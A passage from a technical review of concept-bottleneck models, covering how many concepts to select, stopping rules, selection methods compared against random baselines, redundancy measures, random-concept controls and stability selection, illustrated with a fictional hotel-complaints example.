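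*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites this study for a strict upper bound of 32 concepts, but the evidence doesn't support a strict limit. A fifth of the participants preferred explanations with 32 concepts, and nothing in the results suggests that longer explanations stop working. The participants also had to find each concept in a photograph, which takes longer than reading a list of reasons with the answers filled in.

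Other things besides the number of concepts matter to readers. Bogani and colleagues ran two studies with 705 people in total, one with emails and one with birds, and used six concepts in both. The concepts helped only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and changed the concepts' values. Six vague concepts may be harder to use than ten clear ones, although neither study varied the number of concepts.

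For text, a limit of 8 to 16 concepts per prediction is a reasonable starting point until someone tests it on readers. The limit applies to what a reader sees at one time, so the whole model can use more concepts.

### Stopping rules

Suppose the hotel now runs forward selection on 400 candidates and uses cross-validation on 2,000 complaints to estimate the error at each size. The figures are fictional:

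| Concepts in the model | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 18.5% | 14.4% | 13.6% | 13.3% | 13.1% | 13.0% | 13.2% |

The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number of concepts. This makes the number of language-model calls predictable, and it is the right choice when the hotel has a limit of, say, ten calls per complaint. But the same number can be too large for an easy task and too small for a hard one. LaBo keeps 50 concepts per class by default, and with all the training images, keeping half as many would have lowered accuracy by 0.45 points.

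Cross-validation error is lowest with 24 concepts, which is the natural choice if only accuracy matters. However, the last 12 concepts reduce the error by just 0.6 points, and with a different random division into folds the minimum might well be at 16 or 28.

The one-standard-error rule selects the smallest model whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. With 2,000 complaints and a minimum error of 13%, the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.13\times0.87/2000}$, or 0.75 points. The smallest model with an error of at most 13.75% has 12 concepts. The rule is a good default for explanations because it adds concepts only when the data can distinguish the improvement from noise.

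The number of concepts the rule selects depends on the amount of data. If the same errors were measured on 500 complaints, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the rule would select eight concepts. With 20,000 complaints, the standard error would be 0.24 points and the rule would select 20. The reader's needs are the same in all three cases, so someone with a very large dataset may prefer to decide directly how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

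A plateau rule stops adding concepts when they no longer help much, so the search can end without fitting the larger models. If each step of four concepts must reduce the error by at least one point, selection ends with eight concepts, because the next four reduce it by only 0.8 points. If half a point is enough, selection ends with 12. The threshold is a judgement about how much accuracy an extra concept should add, so it is best to set it before looking at the curve.

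Plateau rules can stop too soon when concepts work only in combination. In the earlier example with cheap and luxurious hotels, the second step of forward selection raised R² by 0.04 and the third by 0.76. A rule that required a gain of 0.05 would have stopped the search before it completed the best pair. It is safer to stop only after several steps in a row with little gain. Stammer and colleagues do this using both validation accuracy and the share of the teacher's variance that the chosen features explain. Explained variance can keep rising while accuracy is flat, so the search can continue long enough for a useful feature to take effect. They then return to the set with the best validation accuracy, which is not necessarily the shortest set on the plateau.

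The number of reasons a reader can handle depends on the reader, not on the error curve. If the hotel's staff can deal with eight reasons per complaint, the hotel can take the 12 concepts from the one-standard-error rule and count how many contribute to each prediction. If nearly all predictions use eight or fewer, there is no reason to shrink the model. If many use more, a stronger penalty or a smaller budget is worth the loss in accuracy.

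Whichever rule the hotel uses to choose the number of concepts, the lowest of the seven errors on the curve is a slightly optimistic estimate, because the hotel picked it after seeing them all. The hotel should measure final accuracy on complaints it didn't use to make that choice.

### Letting the length vary with the input

A fixed length suits neither easy nor hard inputs very well. Stammer and colleagues instead order the concepts and train the head to predict from any number of them, starting from the top. The Matryoshka models do the same for a few fixed sizes. At prediction time, Stammer and colleagues add concepts one by one until the probability of the leading class passes a threshold.

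In three examples from image tasks, the classifier passed 90% confidence after two concepts for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but for a polar bear it needed five to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%.

The same method could save money on text. Suppose 70% of complaints need only the first four questions and the other 30% need all 20. The average is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8 questions per complaint, less than half of the full 20.

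Stopping by confidence has two weaknesses. An overconfident head will stop early on some complaints that it gets wrong, when another question might have corrected the mistake. The questions also come in the same order for every input, so if "disputes a charge" is 15th, even an obvious billing complaint may have to go through 14 irrelevant questions first. A long sequence can therefore mean that the class is rare rather than that the complaint is difficult.

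Schrodi and colleagues let the input determine which concepts to use as well as how many. They published a later version in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 as *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*. Each concept's score passes through a gate,

$$\pi_j(x)=\max(0,\;s_j(x)-o_j),$$

where $s_j(x)$ is the score of input $x$ on concept $j$ and $o_j$ is an offset learned in training. With an offset of 0.3, a score of 0.25 becomes 0 and a score of 0.7 becomes 0.4. An elastic-net penalty on the gate's outputs pushes most of them to zero for any one input, and a second penalty keeps the head's weights sparse. Training also switches off a random 20% of the concepts at each step, so that the head doesn't rely too heavily on one.

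These are the results on three image datasets, the last of which consists of photographs of 365 kinds of places:

| Dataset | Concepts available | Concepts active per image | Accuracy | Accuracy without gate or random switching-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 21.0 | 79.03% | 79.60% |
| Birds | 200 | 80.8 | 74.58% | 74.64% |
| Places | 1,825 | 51.4 | 50.86% | 51.90% |

On ImageNet, the gate removed more than 99% of the concepts from an average prediction and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. On the bird dataset it left 81 concepts active, which is far too many to read, although any single class gives a non-zero weight to only some of them. The penalty on the gate therefore has to be adjusted to the number of concepts a reader can handle, just as a penalty on the weights does.

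The gate also needs a concept's score before it can discard the concept, so it shortens explanations but doesn't reduce the number of language-model calls. An ordered list that stops early does reduce it. And because different inputs use different concepts, checking the whole ImageNet model still requires examining 3,000 concepts.

### What an average length hides

All these figures are averages, so very different models can have the same one. A news classifier with 14 classes has an NEC of 5 whether every class uses five concepts or 13 classes use three each and the last uses 31. Srivastava and colleagues plotted how many concepts each class used in two of their models trained at an NEC of 5. Most classes used about five, but a few used more.

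The average can fall while the longest explanations grow. In the complaints example, 70% needed four concepts and 30% needed 20, for an average of 8.8. Suppose a new version needs two for the easy complaints and 22 for the hard ones. The average drops to 8.0, which looks like an improvement, but the explanations that were already too long have grown by two concepts.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* avoids this problem by measuring the share of explanations that have at most K concepts, for different values of K. In every case tested, most explanations from its own method had eight or fewer concepts. For the hotel, the share with at most eight is 70% in both versions, so by this measure the new version does not bring any more complaints within the reader's limit.

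Accuracy should also be broken down by explanation length. If the classifier is right on 95% of the easy complaints and 70% of the hard ones, its overall accuracy is 87.5%. Staff are most likely to read the explanation when a prediction looks doubtful, which happens mostly with hard complaints. They would then typically have to read a list of 20 or more concepts for a prediction that is wrong 30% of the time.

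## What the selection rule changes: accuracy and redundancy compared

A fair comparison of selection rules keeps the pool, the scores and the budget fixed and changes only the rule. Three research groups have run tests close to this, all on images. In their results, the advantage of a deliberate rule over a random draw from the same pool ranges from nearly 28 points to below zero.

### Fifty concepts per class

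Yang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing 50 concepts for each class. "Similarity" keeps the concepts with the highest average score on the class's own images. "Coverage" and "discriminability" use one term of LaBo's objective each, and "combined" uses both. These are average accuracies over 11 datasets, by number of training images per class:

| Images per class | Random | Similarity | Coverage | Discriminability | Combined |
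|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.24% | 54.59% | 59.73% | 60.99% | 63.03% |
| 2 | 64.71% | 61.42% | 65.93% | 66.49% | 67.79% |
| 4 | 70.42% | 67.17% | 70.82% | 70.93% | 71.88% |
| 8 | 74.07% | 72.66% | 74.71% | 74.81% | 76.08% |
| 16 | 78.29% | 77.32% | 78.90% | 77.90% | 79.10% |
| All | 85.06% | 84.88% | 85.60% | 85.31% | 85.71% |

With one image per class, the combined objective beats random selection by 3.8 points. With all the images, it leads by less than 0.7.

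Random selection is a strong baseline, partly because it draws each class's concepts from those GPT-3 wrote for that class, most of which are relevant. It also draws many concepts. A dataset with 100 classes gets 5,000, while the image embeddings used to compute the scores have only 768 numbers each. With plenty of labelled images, almost any draw of that size gives the head most of the information needed to classify them.

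When data is scarce, using the two terms together adds more than the sum of their separate gains. With one image per class, coverage alone adds 0.5 points to random selection and discriminability alone adds 1.8, but together they add 3.8. Either term alone outperforms random selection in every row but one. With 16 images per class, discriminability alone is 0.4 points worse than random selection, although Yang and colleagues write that either term alone outperforms it.

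Some of the combined rule's advantage may come from tuning its two weights. Tuning could reduce the rule to discriminability alone whenever that worked better, whereas random selection has nothing to tune.

Selecting by similarity does worse than selecting at random in all six rows. The concepts closest to a class's images tend to be close to one another, so the 50 selected concepts probably repeat a few ideas in different words. Ranking has the same problem in the hotel example, where it picks both "friendly staff" and "good service".

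In Yang and colleagues' test of bottleneck sizes, the combined objective with 25 concepts per class was more accurate than the random selection reported here with 50, regardless of the amount of data. So even where a good selection rule adds little accuracy, it can halve the number of concepts without lowering accuracy.

### A tree with few concepts at each branch

Wang and Paschke found much larger differences, but their classifier works differently. It sorts an image step by step down a decision tree:

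1. Average the CLIP embeddings of each class's training images.
2. Merge the most similar classes into groups, then merge those groups, until there is a single tree.
3. Prune the tree. For the comparisons with other models, Wang and Paschke kept exactly four branching points.
4. At each branching point, pool the candidate concepts of all the classes below it and select a few.
5. Train a small linear head at each point to choose the next branch from those concepts alone.

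Concepts such as fur texture first help send a photograph of a cat to "animal" rather than "vehicle". It then goes to "domesticated", and finally whiskers separate it from dogs and horses. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it, adjusted by a learned constant for that class. Concepts about vehicle doors are on another branch, so they have little effect on the choice between cat and dog.

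The test covered CIFAR-10, UCF101 (still frames from videos of 101 human actions) and CUB (the photographs of 200 bird species that appear throughout this literature):

| Dataset | Random | Similarity | Orthogonality | Submodular | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.25% | 83.79% | 79.31% | 87.18% | 92.26% |
| UCF101 | 81.79% | 80.85% | 77.51% | 83.29% | 85.44% |
| CUB | 57.54% | 52.08% | 61.63% | 59.71% | 65.79% |

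L1 has the highest accuracy on all three datasets, ahead of the submodular rule by 5.1, 2.2 and 6.1 points. The table has no error bars, but in the main experiment the L1 version averaged 91.59% on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

The order of the other rules is less stable. In their summary, Wang and Paschke rank the submodular rule above both similarity and orthogonality, but on the birds orthogonality is 1.9 points ahead of it. Their "orthogonality" rule is facility location, which measures coverage but not discriminability, so adding discriminability seems to have made the selection worse on the birds, possibly because LaBo's entropy score varies little when 200 classes look alike. On the other two datasets, coverage alone is worse than a random draw.

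The rules also differ in the information they use. Random selection and orthogonality don't use the training images. Similarity uses the images but not their labels. The submodular rule uses both, but measures each concept's discriminability separately. Only L1 fits all the candidates jointly, using the labels and the same scores that the finished classifier will use. Its objective is close to that of the head it selects concepts for, which gives it an advantage when the rules are compared on accuracy.

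Most of L1's lead over submodular selection seems to depend on the tree. Wang and Paschke also ran LaBo, which uses submodular selection, as an ordinary flat model with the same candidates and total budgets. It reached 90.93%, 84.62% and 65.13%, which is 3.8, 1.3 and 5.4 points better than submodular selection in the tree and only about one point behind L1 in the tree. The comparison is rough because the flat and tree models have different heads.

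There are two likely reasons. The first is that the tree divides its budget of concepts (60 for CIFAR-10, 202 for UCF101 and 400 for CUB) among four branching points, which leaves an average of about 15, 50 and 100 at each. The second is that errors accumulate down the tree. If an image has to pass three branching points and each sends 95% of images the right way, only about 86% reach the right class.

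### When random selection wins

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of budget more directly in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model has one concept layer for images and another for text, both built on CLIP. It passes the class name through the text layer and compares the result with the image's concept scores, instead of learning a weight for each concept and class. Each prediction uses only the five concepts that contribute most, however many the model contains.

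They first trained this model on the full pool and ranked the concepts by how strongly the text layer responded to them, averaged over all class names. They then retrained on only the top-ranked concepts. For comparison, they retrained on random subsets of the same size and also tried deleting the low-ranked concepts without retraining.

| Concepts kept | Ranked, retrained | Random, retrained | Ranked, not retrained |
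|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 50 | 38.62% | 10.92% | 10.10% |
| CUB, 100 | 48.08% | 24.25% | 18.76% |
| CUB, 200 | 60.16% | 65.54% | 48.62% |
| CUB, 300 | 70.74% | 72.44% | 68.43% |
| CUB, all 370 | 76.46% | | 76.46% |
| ImageNet, 500 | 69.33% | 64.69% | 63.93% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 | 77.54% | 74.61% | 76.56% |
| ImageNet, 2,000 | 80.38% | 80.01% | 81.75% |
| ImageNet, 3,000 | 80.89% | 81.51% | 81.76% |
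| ImageNet, all 4,751 | 81.74% | | 81.74% |

On the bird dataset, ranking beats random selection by 27.7 points with 50 concepts but trails it by 5.4 with 200. On ImageNet, ranking leads by 4.6 points with 500 concepts and trails by 0.6 with 3,000. Each random-selection figure seems to come from a single draw, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues have a good explanation for the reversal, based on how many bird photographs had at least one of the selected concepts marked as present in the training data. With 50 concepts, the ranked set covered 44.8% of the photographs and the random set 22.6%. With 200, the ranked set covered 82.9% and the random set 85.4%. The random set overtakes the ranked set in both coverage and accuracy between 100 and 200 concepts.

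The ranking favours concepts that fit many class names, which is useful when only a few can be selected. But broad concepts overlap, and the ranking doesn't penalise overlap. Concepts that identify just one or two species probably rank near the bottom, whereas a random draw is as likely to pick them as any others.

Retraining matters most when the budget is small. Deletion without retraining gives accuracy 28.5 points lower than retraining with 50 bird concepts, but no lower with 2,000 ImageNet concepts. Shi and colleagues could delete more than half of the pool without changing accuracy.

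### Why the results differ

Here are the leads over random selection when all the training images are available:

| Test | Rule | Concepts per class | Lead over random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 11 datasets | Combined objective | 50 | 0.7 |
| Wang and Paschke, CIFAR-10 | L1, in a tree | 6 | 11.0 |
| Wang and Paschke, UCF101 | L1, in a tree | 2 | 3.7 |
| Wang and Paschke, CUB | L1, in a tree | 2 | 8.3 |
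| Shi and colleagues, ImageNet | Ranking | 3 | −0.6 |
| Shi and colleagues, ImageNet | Ranking | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Shi and colleagues, CUB | Ranking | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| Shi and colleagues, CUB | Ranking | 0.25 | 27.7 |

The budget explains much of this. When a model keeps 3,000 of 4,751 concepts, a random draw shares about 63% of its concepts with any other selection of that size, so the rule can't change much. The average overlap falls to only 2% when a model keeps ten of 500, so the rule should matter most for short text explanations.

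L1 gains 3.7 to 8.3 points with two concepts per class, while Shi and colleagues' ranking gains nothing with three, so budget alone doesn't explain the difference. The tree's divided budget explains part of it. The rest is probably because L1 uses the labels directly and accounts for overlap between concepts, whereas the ranking ignores overlap and uses labels only through the model it comes from.

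Careful selection matters more when labels are scarce, because a head trained on many labels can give poor concepts little weight. But scarce labels also make the rules that depend on them less reliable. Wang and Paschke tested L1 only with plenty of images, so its large lead is not evidence that it would select well from one example per class. In that setting, the best-supported choice is LaBo's combined objective, whose coverage term needs no labels.

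None of the three tests included forward selection. The closest is an ablation by Stammer and colleagues, whose residual-based rule is a form of orthogonal matching pursuit. They compared the full method, random selection, and the residual score without the steps that narrow down the candidates. This last version used 191 features on average and ended 1.3 points below the black-box teacher, about halfway between the other two in both feature count and accuracy. The score therefore accounts for about half of the full method's improvement over random selection.

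### What carries over to text

No published test seems to compare these rules on a single pool of generated text concepts. Papers on text systems generally use one rule and report how well the whole system works. For example, *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses forward selection to find complementary features in a pool defined by a language model. Its data includes Kickstarter project names and book reviews.

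The closest evidence on text is an ablation in which Bhan and colleagues replaced their importance scores with random numbers and lost at most one point of accuracy with 12 to 19 concepts. The selection was still far from random, because it drew concepts from different groups and favoured those that the model could detect easily. Label leakage may also have hidden any remaining difference. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the image results for small budgets.

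*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) notes that the most strongly activated features of a sparse autoencoder are substantially correlated, which is a drawback when the goal is diverse concepts. This is only a small piece of evidence on redundancy, but it makes choosing text features by activation strength likely to fail in the same way as choosing by similarity does on images.

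Some of the image findings should carry over to text because L1 and forward selection perform the same calculations on a score matrix whether its rows represent birds or hotel reviews. In either case, overlapping columns waste places in the selection, and each poor choice matters more when fewer concepts can be selected.

The size of the effects may be quite different, mainly because of the scores. CLIP gives every image a continuous score on every concept, so even a poorly chosen concept carries some information about each image. A language model's yes/no answers carry much less. Suppose each concept in a pool applies to 5% of reviews, independently of the others. Ten concepts picked at random would then leave

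$$0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$$

of the reviews without a single yes. All of these reviews have identical scores, so the classifier must give them all the same prediction. With 50 concepts the share falls to 8%. This resembles the coverage problem in the bird photographs, and it suggests that selection could matter more for yes/no answers than for embedding scores.

Sentiment tasks also have fewer classes than the bird tests. Ten concepts for two sentiment classes is five per class, which would be a lot in the bird tests. But the reasons a text is positive vary far more than the features that identify a painted bunting, so the number of concepts per class is a poor guide to how restrictive a text budget is.

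Anyone with a score matrix can run the missing comparison on their own task. Nearly all of the cost is in the language model's answers, which every rule can reuse. It makes sense to draw the random sets at least 20 times, because a single draw of ten concepts can be unusually good or bad by chance.

### Measuring redundancy

Accuracy doesn't show whether a selection repeats itself. Three measures do, and each takes a few lines of code.

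**Mean nearest-neighbour cosine** compares wording. For every chosen concept, find the most similar other concept in the set, and average these cosines:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i\in S}\;\max_{j\in S,\,j\ne i}\cos(u_i,u_j),$$

where $u_i$ is the embedding of concept $i$. The average over all pairs is less useful, because a few duplicates can disappear among many unrelated pairs.

**Score correlation** compares the inputs on which the concepts score high. It uses the same formula but replaces the cosine with the absolute correlation between two columns of the score matrix.

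**Effective rank**, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli introduced in 2007, estimates how many independent concepts the set is worth. Take the correlation matrix of the chosen columns, divide its eigenvalues by k so that they add up to 1, and call the results $p_1,\dots,p_k$. Then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank equals k if all the columns are uncorrelated and 1 if they are all copies of one another. For two concepts with a correlation of $r$, the eigenvalues are $1+r$ and $1-r$. Friendly staff (A) and good service (B) have a correlation of 0.9, so the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, their shares are 0.95 and 0.05, and the effective rank is 1.22.

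Here are the three measures for four selections from the hotel pool, where C is a clean room and D is breakfast:

| Set | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Nearest-neighbour score correlation | Effective rank | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0.368 |
| A, C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 0.473 |
| A, B, C | 0.76 | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.479 |
| A, C, D | 0.47 | 0.13 | 2.96 | 0.483 |

Adding B to A and C raises the effective rank by only 0.16, so the third line of the explanation adds almost no new information. Adding D raises it by 1.00, although breakfast has little to do with satisfaction, so low redundancy does not show that the concepts are useful. High redundancy is also not always a fault. The hotel concepts "cheap" and "luxurious" have a correlation of −0.90 and the same effective rank as A and B, but together they explain 80% of the variance. It is best to report redundancy alongside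 accuracy and to compare sets of the same size.

Papers rarely report redundancy alongside accuracy, and none of the three image comparisons does. Wang and Paschke blame redundancy for the poor results of similarity selection, which is plausible, but they infer it from the accuracies. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, list concept redundancy and a lack of principled metrics among the field's three fundamental challenges.

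*Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines a concept as redundant if it contributes to no label, or if it is active for exactly the same labels as another concept. The second condition would be far too strict for most text tasks. With two classes, a concept can be active for the first, the second or both, so at most three concepts could count as different. "Mentions bedbugs" and "mentions a rude receptionist" would be duplicates because both indicate a dissatisfied guest. The paper also compares how much each concept contributes to each label, which makes the definition less strict, but two concepts can contribute equally and still apply to different reviews.

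### Whether the concepts still mean what they say

A rule can raise accuracy and still produce worse explanations. Yang and colleagues tested this with human judges, using models trained on all the images. From each of the 11 datasets they took 20 classes and the five concepts with the largest weights for each, and three people judged every concept in two ways:

- **Factuality:** the judges see ten images of the class and select those that the concept describes. The measure is the share they select.
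- **Groundability:** the judges do the same with the ten images on which CLIP gives the concept its highest scores.

They also marked concepts that were not visual, made no sense or contained words they didn't know.

| Measure | Combined objective | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |
| Not visual | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Makes no sense | 8.0% | 9.6% |
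| Unknown words | 10.2% | 10.5% |

The selected concepts describe their classes about as well as random ones; the difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance with 1,100 concepts. But their groundability is more than a third lower. Of the ten images that CLIP ranks as the best examples of a concept, people agree with CLIP on an average of 1.4 for selected concepts and 2.3 for random ones. On ImageNet alone, the combined objective did better on both measures, so the drop comes from the other datasets. Yang and colleagues note that the low resolution of the CIFAR images made judging harder.

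Their explanation is that the objective favours specific and varied concepts, which are harder for CLIP to match to images. Another possible reason is that discriminability is calculated from CLIP's scores. If CLIP's scores for "long, slender antennae" happen to separate ants from other insects because of the background, the concept gets a high discriminability score even though CLIP isn't detecting antennae. Any rule that rewards useful scores, including L1 and forward selection, can select such concepts. The same could happen with text whenever a scorer's errors correlate with the label.

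Selection can make concepts easier or harder to interpret. Stammer and colleagues measured whether the image regions that most strongly activate each feature are consistent in meaning. The consistency score rose from 0.272 with random selection to 0.362 with the full method. On text, selection with a trained teacher also made the features' descriptions better predictors of their activity. The correlation rose from 0.33 for the whole pool to 0.47 for the selected features on AG News, and from 0.45 to 0.53 on PubMed-20k. With the untrained teacher, selection favored features that imitated a poor classifier, and the correlation on AG News fell from 0.16 to 0.09.

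## Checking that the selected concepts deserve their place

A short list of distinct concepts can still have faults that accuracy doesn't reveal. The scores may carry information unrelated to the concepts' names, or a useless concept may have looked good in one sample of texts. Several checks can detect these faults, and most reuse the existing score matrix, so they need few new language-model answers.

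### Random concepts as a control

The random-concept control is the same model built with concepts unrelated to the task. If accuracy hardly falls, the meaning of the selected concepts contributed little to it.

Wang and Paschke ran this control on CIFAR-10. They made phrases by joining one to five random words from an English word list, scored the images on them with CLIP, and trained an ordinary flat model:

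| Random phrases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 | 63.46% |
| 16 | 72.02% |
| 32 | 84.01% |
| 64 | 89.78% |
| 128 | 91.26% |
| 512 | 92.63% |

A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings without a bottleneck, reached 94.59%. The model using 64 meaningless phrases scored less than five points lower.

The cause is the one that makes comparisons at a high NEC unreliable: with enough concepts, the scores determine the whole embedding. Suppose, for example, that an embedding had only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the class depended only on $x_1$. Two random phrases have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), so an image's scores on them are

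$$s_1=0.6x_1+0.8x_2,\qquad s_2=0.8x_1-0.6x_2.$$

The head can recover $x_1$ exactly as $0.6s_1+0.8s_2$. The CLIP embeddings here have 512 numbers, so 512 sufficiently different phrases recover the whole embedding. Fewer phrases recover only part of it, but that part is often enough. Ten very different classes probably lie far apart in the embedding space, which would explain why 64 phrases did so well.

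Other models show the same result. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using random strings of letters as concepts, and again using terms from Roman law. They argue that comparisons with irrelevant concepts should be standard. *Post-hoc* models, which add a concept layer to an already trained classifier, have the same problem. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that learned concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy than the same number of random ones.

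Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step between the embedding and the concept scores. Without it, the concept layer and the head would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The extra step prevents that, but it doesn't limit how much information the scores carry, so the control is still worth running.

The useful figure is the gap between real and random concepts at the same budget. Wang and Paschke report it as a percentage of the random model's accuracy. These are their results for LaBo's concepts:

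| Dataset | Concepts | LaBo | Random | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 90.93% | 89.20% | 1.9% |
| UCF101 | 202 | 84.62% | 79.15% | 6.9% |
| Birds | 400 | 65.13% | 52.23% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.86% | 72.82% | 0.1% |

On ImageNet, the choice of concepts makes no difference to accuracy because there are more concepts than embedding dimensions. On the bird dataset, the choice matters a great deal even with 400 concepts, probably because the differences between 200 similar species are finer and random phrases capture them less well.

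In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already found that meaning matters most when the set is small. On the birds, 512 random phrases did as well as 512 concepts from GPT-3, and 256 did nearly as well, but accuracy dropped sharply with 64. They also tried phrases made of random colours followed by "wings". These did better than random phrases in small sets but worse in large ones, because their similar embeddings repeat the same information.

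This led them to search for small sets directly. Their method learns k vectors that classify the images well while staying close to the embeddings of real concepts, then replaces each vector with the nearest concept in the pool. With 32 concepts for 200 species, it reached 60.27% accuracy, about the same as LaBo's 60.93% with 200 concepts.

Random concepts can convey much less about the label when a language model answers yes or no for each one. Each answer carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and an irrelevant phrase gets "no" almost every time. If one review in 100 gets a yes, each answer carries 0.08 bits, so ten such answers carry at most 0.8 bits about the label.

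For the same reason, random phrases are too weak a control when the scores are yes/no answers. A stronger control uses sensible questions that were written for another task, such as judging film reviews, and that get yes answers about as often as the selected concepts do. The scorer must also have no access to the label. De Santis and colleagues trace the leakage that remains in the image model VLG-CBM to a labelling process that depends on each image's class.

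### Repeating the selection on resampled texts

If a concept owes its place to a few unusual reviews, a slightly different sample would probably have left it out. Stability selection, the method behind the 35 questions about brain activity, tests for this. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random half of the texts.
2. Run the selection rule on that half.
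3. Repeat, typically about 100 times.
4. Keep the concepts that the rule selected in more than a set share of the runs.

The selection rule can be L1, forward selection or orthogonal matching pursuit. Bootstrap samples, which are the same size as the original dataset but can include the same text more than once, behave similarly. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) describes an earlier method, Bolasso, as the bootstrap version.

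Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of bacteria, with 4,088 gene measurements each. They left six genes unchanged and shuffled the values of all the others across the samples, which made those genes useless. L1 with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes. The four genes that stability selection ranked highest were all unchanged ones. A variant that also randomly varies the penalty on each gene ranked all six unchanged genes above every shuffled one.

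They also proved a limit on mistakes. If each run selects $q$ of $M$ concepts on average and the cutoff is $\pi$, which must be above one half, the expected number of useless concepts that pass is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)M}.$$

If each run selects ten of 500 concepts and the cutoff is 0.9, the limit is 100/(0.8 × 500) = 0.25. With a cutoff of 0.6, it is 1. The proof assumes that all useless concepts are equally likely to be selected. This is doubtful for a generated pool, because some concepts are much more common in the texts than others. Rajen Shah and Richard Samworth later proved limits that don't need this assumption.

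Near-duplicates cause a different problem because they split the selections between them. In the hotel example, friendly staff (A) predicts satisfaction only slightly better than good service (B). Their true correlations with satisfaction differ by only 0.02, but in a sample of 100 reviews the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.036, so B will look better than A in about 29% of samples. Forward selection with a budget of two would pick C, the clean room, nearly every time, along with A in roughly 71% of runs and B in 29%. A selection-frequency cutoff of 0.75 would reject both A and B, although one or the other appears in almost every run.

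Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, show how serious this problem can be by simulating 200 observations of 100 features: ten near-copies of one important hidden variable, ten weaker features that also mattered, and 80 useless ones. L1 tended to select one copy per run, so the selections were split among the ten copies, and each ranked below many of the weaker features. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted less accurately than a single L1 fit.

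Faletto and Bien solve this by counting how often the rule selects at least one member of a cluster. A and B together would then score close to 100%. They then use a weighted average of the members as a single feature. For a readable explanation, keeping the member with the clearest wording is simpler.

The clusters should reflect what the concepts detect as well as how they are worded. Feng and colleagues count two concepts as a match if their answers have an absolute correlation above 0.5, and they checked the matches by hand. This rule also groups a concept with its opposite. It is best to report counts for both names and clusters, since a name can be unstable within a stable cluster just because the wording varies, while an unstable cluster means the data doesn't clearly support the concept.

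A high count isn't proof of quality. A concept that restates the label, if it got past the earlier filters, would survive every run.

### A distribution over concept sets

BC-LLM, the system that Feng and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, produces many concept sets instead of one. The share of sets that contain a concept estimates the probability that it belongs in the model, given the data. There is no fixed pool, because a language model proposes new concepts along the way:

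1. The language model lists short keyphrases for every text, such as "chronic kidney disease". A regression finds the keyphrases that best predict the label, and the language model turns these into K starting concepts.
2. The system removes one concept and draws a random half of the texts.
3. On that half, it finds the keyphrases that add most to the remaining concepts. The language model uses them to propose ten replacements.
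4. The language model answers all ten questions about a text in one call.
5. The other half of the texts decides whether a replacement gets in.
6. The system moves on to the next concept, and goes through the whole set about five times.

If $S$ is the half used for proposals and $S^c$ the other half, the version with a single candidate accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{p(y_{S^c}\mid y_S,\text{ new set})}{p(y_{S^c}\mid y_S,\text{ old set})}\right).$$

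Each $p$ is the probability that a logistic regression on those concepts assigns to the labels in the second half, after being fitted to the first half and averaged over plausible weights. The method always accepts a replacement that makes the labels more likely, and accepts one that makes them a third as likely a third of the time. Concepts that predict about equally well, such as A and B, therefore keep replacing each other, and their shares show that the data are not enough to choose between them.

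Feng and colleagues proved that the long-run share of the best set of K concepts approaches 100% as the number of texts grows, even if the language model's proposals are inconsistent. The main condition is that, for any K − 1 concepts already in place, the best concept to add belongs to the best set and the language model has a reasonable chance of proposing it.

That condition can fail. The best pair in the hotel pool is A and C, but if breakfast is the concept in place, the best addition is the broad concept F, "says the hotel is well run", which isn't in that pair. Unlike forward selection, BC-LLM can replace F later and so could still reach A and C, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

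Feng and colleagues tested whether BC-LLM recovers the right concepts, using real patient notes with artificial outcomes. They generated each outcome from five facts in the note: alcohol, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. BC-LLM recovered these concepts better than the competing methods. With 400 notes, it predicted as well as a model given the true concepts. It also kept several wordings of the smoking concept, which is reasonable because nothing in the notes distinguished them.

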